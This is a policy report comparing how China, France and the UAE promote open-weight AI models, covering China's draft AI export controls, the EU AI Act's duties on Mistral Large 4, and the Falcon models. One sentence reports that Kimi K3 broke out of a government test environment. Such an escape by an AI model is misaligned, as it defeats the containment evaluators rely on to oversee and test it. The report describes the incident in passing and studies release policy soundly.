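A treaty limiting the release of model weights would still be subject to the Constitution. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that an international agreement can give the government powers that the Constitution denies it. If American courts decided that a ban on publishing weights violated the First Amendment, the United States could not enforce it at home, even if the ban were part of a treaty that the president had signed and the Senate had approved.

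## Why does China back open models, and what limits is it considering?

The Chinese government could quickly ban companies from publishing model weights, and a company could not realistically overturn the ban in court. The main obstacle to a ban is the government's own policy of promoting open models. That policy was still in place in early December 2026, but the government had begun to qualify it. Since October, companies have had to register exports of certain AI technologies with the Commerce Ministry. A draft list would require export licences for some of those technologies and ban the export of others.

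Chinese officials usually speak of "open-source" AI, but most leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out.

### What the government has said about openness

In October 2023 President Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, which set out what China wants from international rules. Cheung and Wang quote its call to help developing countries "bridge the gap in AI and its governance capacity". The Initiative also called for testing AI systems according to their risk and managing them by tier and category. China was therefore publicly calling for tiered governance more than a year before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese open models famous.

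China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 proposed cross-border open-source communities and a free flow of technical resources, but only "non-sensitive" ones. It did not define which resources were sensitive.

A month later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. The plan backs open-source communities and encourages universities to count open-source work toward student credit and staff assessments. In October 2025 the Communist Party issued its recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, which called for carrying out AI+ in full and strengthening AI governance. Open source first appeared in the previous five-year plan, in 2021.

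The strongest endorsement came in Xi's keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He began by urging countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Global Times, *Full text*, 2026). He then asked them to keep AI under human control and, in the same passage, to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" (ECNS, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance*, 2026). Chinese diplomats often use that phrase about American export controls, and they could also use it against a release limit that seemed designed to hold China back.

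At the same conference, 29 countries signed up as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) reports that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and AI centres run with regional bodies such as the African Union. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, published an eight-point action plan that also promised support for developing countries. Cheung and Wang compare the organization with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded about a decade earlier to lend to developing countries. Instead of loans, the new organization offers access to models that its members can already download.

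None of these documents requires a Chinese company to publish its weights. They encourage and reward publication, and leave the decision to the developer.

### Why the companies publish

Chinese developers had commercial reasons to publish their models before Xi urged them to. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, its director of product, told an interviewer that the success of R1 changed the leadership's mind. The company saw that it could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money by selling access to it. Li also said that many American customers would not send their data to a service run by a Chinese developer, so Z.ai could not enter the American market without open weights.

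ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, publishes some models but keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has published most of its Qwen family but sold Qwen 3 Max only as a service. According to Chinese press reports that Cheung and Wang cite, Alibaba's engineers argued in January 2026 for releasing weights in full, while its managers cared more about revenue from paid access.

Some Chinese companies would resist a limit on publishing the strongest models more than others. Alibaba's managers already had a financial reason to keep the best Qwen model closed. Smaller companies such as Moonshot would lose more, because they rely on publishing to win attention and trust abroad.

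### What the state gains

The most common explanation for Beijing's support is that China is short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China had five percent of America's computing power, which put it about two years behind. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has said that the gap may not have narrowed. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad will probably make the shortage worse. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the rule's limit need a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue doing so, according to *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a guide to the rule by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad.

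Releasing open weights helps Chinese companies cope with a shortage of processors. Outside developers find faults in a model and build improved versions of it. These developers also run the model on their own processors, so the company that made it needs fewer. But most of the shortage remains, because publishing weights doesn't supply the processors needed to train the next model. American rivals can also study the published weights.

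A second motive is to help Chinese chipmakers compete with Nvidia. Liang estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Nvidia also benefits from CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips. Once a model's weights are public, any Chinese chipmaker can tune its hardware and software to run that model well, without negotiating with the developer.

Chinese writers also connect open weights with AI sovereignty, a state's ability to run and control AI without a foreign supplier's permission. A ministry, bank or army that holds the weights can run the model offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut off its access. The worry about losing access became more concrete in June 2026, when Washington barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models and the company then switched them off for every user in the world, according to The Straits Times'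 *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

But neither of these aims requires publishing weights openly. DeepSeek could share its weights under contract with Huawei, the ministries and the state banks. Huawei could then tune its chips to the model, and the ministries and banks could run it offline, just as well as if the weights were public. A release limit that allowed such private transfers would therefore do little harm to China's progress on chips or its sovereignty at home.

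China's influence abroad depends on publishing its models. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and developers have built more than 100,000 models on Qwen. Singapore's national AI programme used Qwen for one of its own models. Zhang Huibin, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, expects such countries to "naturally accept" the technical standards and norms that come with the models, which he calls "using technology to carry rules".

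Zhang's prediction is less well supported than the download figures. A developer in Brazil can retrain Qwen, remove its political restrictions and ignore Beijing's views on governance. The figures show that many people use Chinese models, but they are little evidence of whether those people's governments have adopted Chinese rules.

How much influence China would lose under a limit depends on where negotiators set the threshold. If the limit exempted ordinary models, most foreign users could carry on as before. China would lose some of the prestige its companies earn by giving away a model close to the best in the world. That prestige matters a good deal to both the companies and the government, but losing some of it would be a smaller sacrifice than giving up open models altogether.

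### What scholars propose

Chinese scholars have discussed limits on open release for several years. The proposal that drew most attention came from a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court held in May 2026. Chen Bing, of Nankai University, suggested three levels of control:

- Developers of basic and general-purpose technology would file details with a regulator.
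- Strategic and frontier technology would face a security assessment and substantive export controls.
- Developers would in principle not open-source core technology that bears on national security, or would open it only within a strictly controlled scope.

Chen's scheme is neither a ruling nor a bill, although the court hosted the discussion and an official court journal published a summary. The Model Law on Artificial Intelligence has no official standing either. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote it on their own initiative, led by Zhou Hui, who also supports tiered regulation.

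Huang Li, a scholar working on a state-funded project, proposes a "negative list" of models that developers may not publish. It would cover any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. This is the Chinese proposal closest to a ban on releasing models above a capability threshold. But almost any good programming model can find some vulnerabilities, so unless Huang's test specified a level of ability, it would forbid most of the models that Beijing wants the world to use.

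Some people in the industry doubt that a limit is needed. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changed little, because few people had the computing power to run them at a scale that could threaten China. The United States had that power, he said, but also had stronger models of its own. His argument applies better to threats from other states than to crime. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, 2026, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

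### What officials had said before October

Some of the scholars' concerns already appeared in official guidance. In September 2025 a national standards committee published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. It warns that extremists could use AI to gain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that flaws in an open-source model can pass into systems built on it. The framework is not binding. China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China and don't cover a developer that only posts weights online.

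In early July 2026, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had spent the past month meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The report relied on three unnamed people. Two said the talks covered open as well as closed models. One said officials had raised the idea of making it an offence under the national security law to leak or steal AI technology, and of restricting who could invest in AI start-ups. The scope of any limits was undecided, and they might apply only to future models.

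The officials were partly reacting to Mythos, Anthropic's model for cybersecurity work. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities feared Washington would use it to exploit weaknesses in Chinese software. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, concluded that China needed its own equivalent of Mythos.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July despite the talks. The same day, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, explained the reasoning behind tiered control to ordinary readers.

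### The October draft

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* [Announcement No. 48], 2026). Of the 40, 23 concern AI. The ministries would ban the export of six of these and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

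The licence requirement would apply to a large model's "core technology", which includes its weights, source code and design. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an American law firm's account of the draft, a model would be covered if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, had at least two trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or ranked in the global top ten for certain abilities at the time of export.

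The threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP also appeared in President Biden's 2023 order and in the abandoned AI Diffusion rule. No Chinese model had reached it by 20 October. ChinaTalk cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research organization, that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

The parameter threshold catches models that the FLOP threshold misses. Many Chinese developers use a "mixture of experts" design, in which the model uses only a small part of its weights for each token. One of Alibaba's models, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters. By Alibaba's usual naming, 95 billion of them, about 4 percent, are active at a time. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. If Alibaba used 35 trillion tokens, a figure assumed here for illustration, the total would be

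6 × (95 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is well below the FLOP threshold, but the model exceeds the parameter threshold. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active for every token, the same training would take about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. ChinaTalk also lists Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max as having more than two trillion parameters. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

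The top-ten threshold is much vaguer. The draft names no ranking organization, and different rankings often disagree. ChinaTalk notes that a top-ten place on a single measure, such as how often people use a model, might be enough, so the threshold could cover a popular but fairly weak model.

The ministries would ban some exports outright, including AI technology for generating malicious code and disguising it from security software, if it meets set thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They would also ban exporting models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category of data under Chinese law.

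Foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app or a paid online service, because the developer would keep the weights. Deploying the model on computers abroad would count as an export, though a developer using its own overseas cloud might get a licence automatically.

### Would the draft stop an open release?

Under the draft, developers could still release most models openly. The Commerce Ministry said that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for automatic licensing, so companies could in effect export as soon as they reported to the ministry (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, Xinhua). A developer with a three-trillion-parameter model would have to tell the ministry about the release and could then, in most cases, publish. Of the six release obligations, this is closest to notice, though the developer would notify only its own government.

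The ministry has not published all the details. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat the promised easing as an exemption that already applies. If officials can refuse an "automatic" licence in a difficult case, they will be able to block a release, even if they seldom do so.

The ban on exporting malicious-code technology is stricter. According to Akin, automatic licences are available for restricted technologies but not for banned ones. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-sourcing or academic papers. A company presumably couldn't use this exemption to escape the ban by publishing first, since the release would itself be the export. But the exemption does protect anything published before the rule takes effect, which gives developers a reason to publish sooner.

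It is unclear whether the ban would reach a general-purpose model that is very good at writing malware. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think a system's classification may depend on whether its developer designed it specifically or mainly for a sensitive use. On that reading, the ban would cover a purpose-built hacking tool but might not cover a powerful chatbot. This matters for a treaty because the models that worry other governments are mostly general-purpose.

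The draft is also weaker than Huang's negative list. It would require only a licence for technology that finds software vulnerabilities, and a company that open-sourced such technology might get one automatically. None of the AI entries Akin lists covers models that could help make biological or chemical weapons. A separate entry would ban exporting methods for making pathogens more dangerous, but it covers laboratory techniques rather than AI models.

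One part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks the ministry wants better data before deciding what to license.

The registration duty seems to cover open releases. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *China won't stop its AI from going global*). It added that AI companies could continue their commercial efforts "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Because the announcement came from a state-affiliated commentator and not the ministry, it is good evidence of how officials apply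 the duty but not an official interpretation.

Public comments closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still described the changes as proposed.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on an open release |
|---|---|---|
| Registration before export | In force since 16 October | The developer registers first, judging by the cases of DeepSeek and MiniMax |
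| Licences for the largest and top-ranked models | Official draft | The developer would get a licence automatically in most cases |
| Export ban on malicious-code technology | Official draft | Release forbidden, but the reach over general-purpose models is unclear |
| Limits on foreign access to the best models | Officials' discussions, as reported in July | Undecided |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Official guidance, not binding | None directly |
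| Chen's three levels | A scholar's proposal | Filing, assessment or no open release, depending on the technology |
| Huang's negative list | A scholar's proposal | Release forbidden for models that aid certain attacks |

### How developers responded

By mid-November several Chinese companies were releasing models with less ability to attack computer systems. Tencent reduced this ability in its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson linked the changes to the proposed export ban. If they are right, the draft was influencing releases before it became law, and developers were not counting on an exemption for general-purpose models.

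However, the draft can't explain everything the companies have done. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organizations about vulnerabilities before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft appeared. Alibaba introduced its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, but it had done the same with Qwen 3 Max, probably for financial reasons. Moonshot had also been embarrassed when Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment run by the British government's AI Security Institute.

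Developers can make an open model less useful to attackers by leaving material about cyberattacks out of its training data. This is harder to undo than refusal training, though someone with suitable data can still train the model on the missing material. Li Xiaojian, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, called the method a good balance between cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

### Keeping technology at home, or preventing harm

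A government can restrict a model's release to protect a national asset or to prevent people from using the model to do harm. Only concern about harm gives the government a reason to want everyone else to follow the same rule.

If China kept its best model private to protect a technological lead, it would lose nothing if an American company published its own model, and Chinese engineers could study the weights for free. But suppose China kept a model private because criminals could use it to shut down a power grid. That restriction would achieve little unless the United States adopted one too, because a published American model with the same ability would threaten Chinese power grids just as much.

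Much of the October draft looks like an effort to protect technology. The top-ten threshold, for example, suits that aim better than it suits safety. A dangerous model that slips to eleventh place is still dangerous, especially if the ten above it are closed, but its design secrets are less valuable. The ministry said it would remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced, according to ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Chinese analysts said in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that one purpose of the list was to prevent the loss of core technology. A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), described the listed technologies as family assets that China now had to guard.

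The ministry explained the ban on malicious-code technology differently, warning that non-state actors could get hold of the technology and endanger both China's security and "the shared security of humanity", as translated in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* (2026). An American or French model could cause the same harm. After the consultation closed, another commentary, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), argued that risk came from the uncontrolled spread of cutting-edge technology.

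These statements may partly be a respectable justification for a policy that also serves China's interests. The ban would apply only to exports, so Chinese agencies could still develop the same abilities for themselves, as Zhou Hongyi recommended. The ministry also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for joint projects, which suits a government seeking influence. A model can be restricted to those members if it is licensed privately, but not if its weights are published.

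Even so, China drafted a ban on exporting one dangerous ability while its president was promoting open-source AI, and the reason it gave also applies to other countries. This is evidence that a state may accept a limit on something it promotes. It is weaker evidence that China would accept a limit written by others, with foreign inspectors testing Chinese models. On that, the ministry said only that China wanted dialogue with other countries about the spread of AI technology and the loss of control over it. The same statement promised automatic licences for open-source releases.

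## How does France support Mistral, and what does EU law already require?

France promotes open-weight AI mainly by supporting one company, Mistral AI of Paris. The EU's AI Act, which applies in France, has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. For the largest models, some of those duties begin before release, and they apply even if the weights are open. France is therefore a test of whether a state can promote open models while accepting release obligations.

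### What the French state does for Mistral

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April 2023. Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, was one of its first investors, according to a profile on the Armenian site Mitk (2026). The profile also describes President Emmanuel Macron's part in a 2025 deal between Mistral and Nvidia to build computing capacity in Europe. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Macron that Mistral needed the support of France's biggest companies, and Macron offered to call them. BNP Paribas, Orange, SNCF and Thales then expressed interest. Macron joined Huang and Mensch on stage that June, and Huang told Mensch that Macron had worked hard for him.

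The French state also buys from Mistral, though less than Macron's enthusiasm might suggest. Speaking from memory, Mensch told a parliamentary inquiry under oath on 12 May 2026 that public orders made up about 20 percent of Mistral's software revenue, and French public orders about 10 percent (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). The French customers include the government's digital directorate, the employment agency France Travail and the armed forces ministry. Luxembourg had adopted Mistral's products more widely in its central administration than France had.

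Most of the money for French computing projects comes from private and foreign investors. Stanciuc (2026), in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*, counted a SoftBank plan worth up to €75 billion and €93 billion in pledges from Choose France, the government's investment summit. One of the largest projects, Campus IA, is a data centre of at least 1.4 gigawatts planned south-east of Paris. Bpifrance has a seat on the board, and a deputy at the hearing said that Abu Dhabi's MGX fund had put in €35 billion. Mensch called Mistral's role in the project "very minor" and its stake tiny. Mistral trains its models on its own machines.

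In June 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced another €655 million in direct public spending on AI in general under the France 2030 programme, Maddyness reported. That is less than a quarter of the €3 billion that Mistral alone raised in September, in a round led by Samsung Electronics that valued it at more than €21 billion. The Mitk profile lists the European Union among the investors.

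Nothing suggests that France makes any of this support conditional on Mistral publishing its weights. The support is also due in large part to Macron. He was still calling for faster investment on 3 December, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026), but he leaves office in 2027 and his successor may care less about Mistral.

### Which models Mistral publishes

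Mensch told the inquiry that he and his co-founders had seen an oligopoly forming while they worked for large American companies. They gave away their first model partly to weaken the established companies. That model, Mistral 7B, came out in September 2023 under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows almost any use. Mixtral followed in December under the same licence.

Mistral has not released the weights of every model since. It sold Mistral Large, its flagship of February 2024, only as a service. That July it released the weights of Large 2 for research, but charged for commercial use. It kept Medium 3 closed in May 2025, then released the weights of Large 3 under Apache 2.0 that December. Like Alibaba, Mistral seems to decide model by model, according to what it hopes to earn.

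Mistral offered a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its paid service on 6 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. It put them on Hugging Face on 29 October, after three weeks of extra training that raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Large 4's licence is a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. According to menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*, anyone may use, change and commercialise the model, but a company needs a separate agreement with Mistral to sell access to it as a hosted service. A bank can therefore run Large 4 on its own servers for free. The hosting restriction also affects how the AI Act treats the model.

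Mistral's Large 4 is a strong model but does not lead the field. In *Mistral Large 4*, Cornelißen (2026) ranked it behind the best Chinese open models overall. Mistral's announcement claimed first place among open-weight models in coding and defensive security. The benchmarks Mistral chose give the coding claim some support. The security claim is harder to accept because Large 4 scored 51 percent on the cyber index in the same announcement, behind a DeepSeek model at 57 and a Xiaomi model at 56.

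Mistral also reported that the model refuses 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests. That figure applies to the model as Mistral published it, before any fine-tuning. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral accepts that the model could make real attacks easier. Although Mistral is France's champion of open weights, it gives a more sensitive version, specialised for cyber work, only to selected partners such as Orange Cyberdefense.

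### Macron's warning at the G7

Days before the G7 met at Évian in June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. Macron warned that American AI companies could lose value if Washington switched off access to their products, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could stop working at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. He welcomed Washington's recognition that such models can be dangerous, but called its response "strictly nationalist".

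The episode strengthens the case in Paris for open weights, because nobody abroad can switch off a model that runs on a French computer. It also gives Mistral a selling point in other countries. A Brazilian ministry that rents a closed model from Mistral depends on French goodwill, just as French users of Claude depended on American goodwill. If the ministry downloads Large 4 instead, it no longer has to trust either government. Three days after the summit, Lellouche (2026) reported in *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source* that Macron had called for support for open source and told Europeans to prefer European technology.

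As in China, though, sovereignty at home doesn't require public weights, since Mistral can install a model privately, as it already does for some customers. If the aim is only a model that no foreign government can turn off, Chinese open weights would work just as well. Macron prefers European technology for other reasons, such as jobs, tax revenue and security.

Macron also asked for tighter rules at the same summit. According to Medias24's *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA*, he said that states must regulate the most advanced models better, to keep them away from authoritarian regimes and from people who could threaten cybersecurity. A developer probably can't publish the weights of such a model and still keep it from those people. Macron didn't address this conflict, perhaps because Mistral's models were not yet advanced enough for it to affect them. He promised to speed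 up investment so that French models could catch up within six to twelve months. If they do, he or his successor will have to choose between supporting the release of their weights and restricting who can get them.

### The dispute over the AI Act in 2023

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, would have regulated AI mainly by how it was used, with strict rules for areas such as hiring and policing. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament also wanted to impose duties on the developers of the underlying models. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules on models. They proposed codes of conduct that developers would write themselves, with no penalties at first.

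Mistral wanted much the same thing as France. Mensch argued publicly that the law should regulate applications, since a general-purpose model has no single use whose safety anyone could check. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a Mistral adviser and shareholder, also campaigned against the proposed rules. It's hard to say how far Mistral changed France's position, because the government wanted a national AI champion and so had its own reasons to oppose the rules.

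In December 2023 the negotiators reached a compromise that kept binding duties for every general-purpose model, added heavier ones for the most capable, and partly exempted open-source models. Macron complained a few days later that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced. France still joined the other 26 governments in approving the text in February 2024. Later that month Mistral released Large, a closed model, and announced a partnership with Microsoft. This annoyed members of the Parliament who had listened to Mistral's case for protecting open European developers.

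### What the Act requires, step by step

Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties if it publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The copyright policy and data summary requirements still apply.

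Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence isn't "free and open-source" if it forbids commercial use or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Large 4's rule on hosted services looks like the second kind of restriction. If it is, Mistral must meet all four duties, even though anyone can download the weights.

The exemption does not apply to a model with "systemic risk", which roughly means that the model is advanced enough to do serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses this risk. That threshold is a tenth of the one in China's October draft, and is probably low enough to cover the largest Chinese training runs, which fall below the Chinese one. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its abilities, and a developer can argue that a model above the threshold is not dangerous.

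The developer of a model with systemic risk has these further duties:

- It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it.
- It must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses.
- It must assess and mitigate the systemic risks.
- It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
- It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion.

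The table applies these rules to three open-weight models.

| Duty | Small model, Apache 2.0 licence | Same model, Large 4's licence | Model with systemic risk, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and data summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation for authorities and for companies building on the model | No | Probably | Yes |
| Notice to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, mitigation, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

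The duties apply to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Moonshot and OpenAI have the same duties as Mistral for models they offer there, and non-EU developers must also appoint a representative in the EU.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mensch said in May that Mistral was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of 2026. At that revenue, the largest possible fine would be €30 million, or 1 percent of what Mistral raised in September.

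### Mistral Large 4 as an example

Mistral's documents do not state whether Large 4 counts as a model with systemic risk, as news.at points out, and the company had still to publish its full technical report when it released the weights. A rough estimate is possible. The model has about 52 billion active parameters. Under the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter for each token, training would reach the threshold after

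10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 52 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.2 × 10¹³ tokens,

or 32 trillion. Several developers have trained recent models on about that many.

The hardware gives a second estimate. Cornelißen reports that Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia processors. Based on figures in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, sixteen H100s perform 10²² operations in a week, so 3,800 would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ a week and pass the threshold in a little over four weeks. Real training runs often reach only about 40 percent of that speed, which would extend the time to about eleven weeks, though newer processors would be faster. A flagship model could easily take that long to train, so Large 4 is probably above the threshold, but only Mistral can confirm it.

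If it is, the duties began well before anyone could download the weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer should estimate the total computing power before a large training run begins. Mistral would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the run would cross the threshold, possibly months before October. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially important for a model that its developer plans to open, because measures to comply with the law may be harder to carry out once the weights are public.

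Before the preview on 6 October, Mistral would have had to evaluate the model and reduce its risks. It has signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with EU law. Under the code, protections should withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, and developers should consider how they will release the model when choosing them. A high refusal rate is therefore not enough by itself for an open model. Signatories also promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to send the Commission a report on it.

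Europeans could use Large 4 in preview for 23 days before anyone could download it. If a test in that period had shown a serious danger, the Commission could have tried to stop Mistral from publishing the weights, but it would have had to act quickly.

After 29 October, Mistral would still have to report serious incidents, but it can't see how people use their own copies of a model and might learn of an incident from news reports. The Commission could order a recall, but the recall would not reach those copies. The law also does little to constrain anyone who removes the safeguards, because under the guidelines a person who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the original training compute. For a model just above the threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The ten-hour fine-tuning job on one H100 described earlier would use about 80,000 times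 less.

### Can promotion and release obligations coexist?

France promotes open-weight models, yet French developers must notify a regulator, test their largest models and reduce the risks before publishing them. Mistral published Large 4 under those rules. This is a counterexample to the claim that a state will not accept a limit on something it promotes, at least if these three requirements, the lightest of the six release obligations, count as limits.

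France accepted the rules under voting pressure, which weakens the example. EU governments adopt such laws by qualified majority, and blocking one takes at least four member states with more than 35 percent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy had enough people but were one country short. Once Germany and Italy dropped their opposition, France would have had to find new allies or be outvoted. A treaty would not create the same pressure, because a state can decline to join. France's consent in February 2024 therefore shows that it could tolerate the duties, but not that it would have taken them on voluntarily.

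Macron's more recent remarks are better evidence of willingness. In a video address that the Ukrainian magazine Focus reported from clips, he praised Mistral as one of the few developers of frontier models in the world and said that AI should be audited and certified in advance, roughly as toys are. Manufacturers can't legally sell a toy in the EU if it fails the safety requirements. Requiring advance certification for open-weight models would go further than the AI Act, which requires developers to test their models but not to wait for a certificate. Macron was speaking loosely, though, and the clips don't show whether he had open models in mind.

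The Act does not set a general ban on releasing model weights. It does not require developers to wait a fixed time before release, or to keep weights private above a certain level of ability. The closest thing to a ban is the promise in the code to hold back a model with unacceptable risks, but each developer mostly decides for itself which risks are acceptable. The Commission's power to restrict a model could amount to a ban on that model, but only after an investigation. France has never agreed to a general rule banning release.

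The duties are also largely untested on open releases. The Commission had held its powers for less than three months when Mistral published Large 4, and there is no public sign that it has used them to delay or change a major open-weight release. So far, the duties have mostly meant paperwork and testing for Mistral. If the Commission told the company to keep a flagship model closed while a Chinese rival published something similar, France might well side with Mistral.

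Developers are pressing for looser rules too. In July 2025 Mensch and the heads of dozens of other European companies asked the EU to postpone parts of the Act for two years, including the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and the duties took effect that August as planned. At the inquiry in May 2026 Mensch complained that the AI Act overlapped with data protection and copyright law, and that such rules favoured large companies over small ones. But he said that Mistral, with 1,000 employees, needed five people to handle compliance, and called this a manageable nuisance.

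## Why does the United Arab Emirates publish the Falcon models?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) publishes open-weight models largely to show that it can make advanced AI as well as buy it. State institutions in Abu Dhabi build the models, so the government could halt a release by instructing them, without needing the legal powers that the EU holds over a private company like Mistral. As of early December 2026, Emirati models were well behind the frontier. The country's data centres may come to matter more to a treaty than its models.

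### From Falcon 40B to Falcon-Emirati

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) makes the Falcon models. It is the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, whose secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, also advises the UAE's president.

| Released | Model | Parameters in the largest version | Standing at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Falcon 40B | 40 billion | First on Hugging Face's ranking of open models |
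| September 2023 | Falcon 180B | 180 billion | First on the same ranking among models without further tuning |
| May 2024 | Falcon 2 | 11 billion | About level with Google's Gemma 7B |
| December 2024 | Falcon 3 | 10 billion | Near the top for its size |
| May 2025 | Falcon-H1 | 34 billion | Comparable with some open models twice its size, by TII's tests |
| January 2026 | Falcon H1R | 7 billion | Ahead of some larger models in mathematics, by TII's tests |
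| October 2026 | Falcon-Emirati | 7 billion | A specialist in Emirati dialect and culture |

In 2023 TII was competing with Meta to publish the best open model in the world. It trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia processors rented from Amazon. By the usual rule of thumb, that took

6 × (180 × 10⁹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 took.

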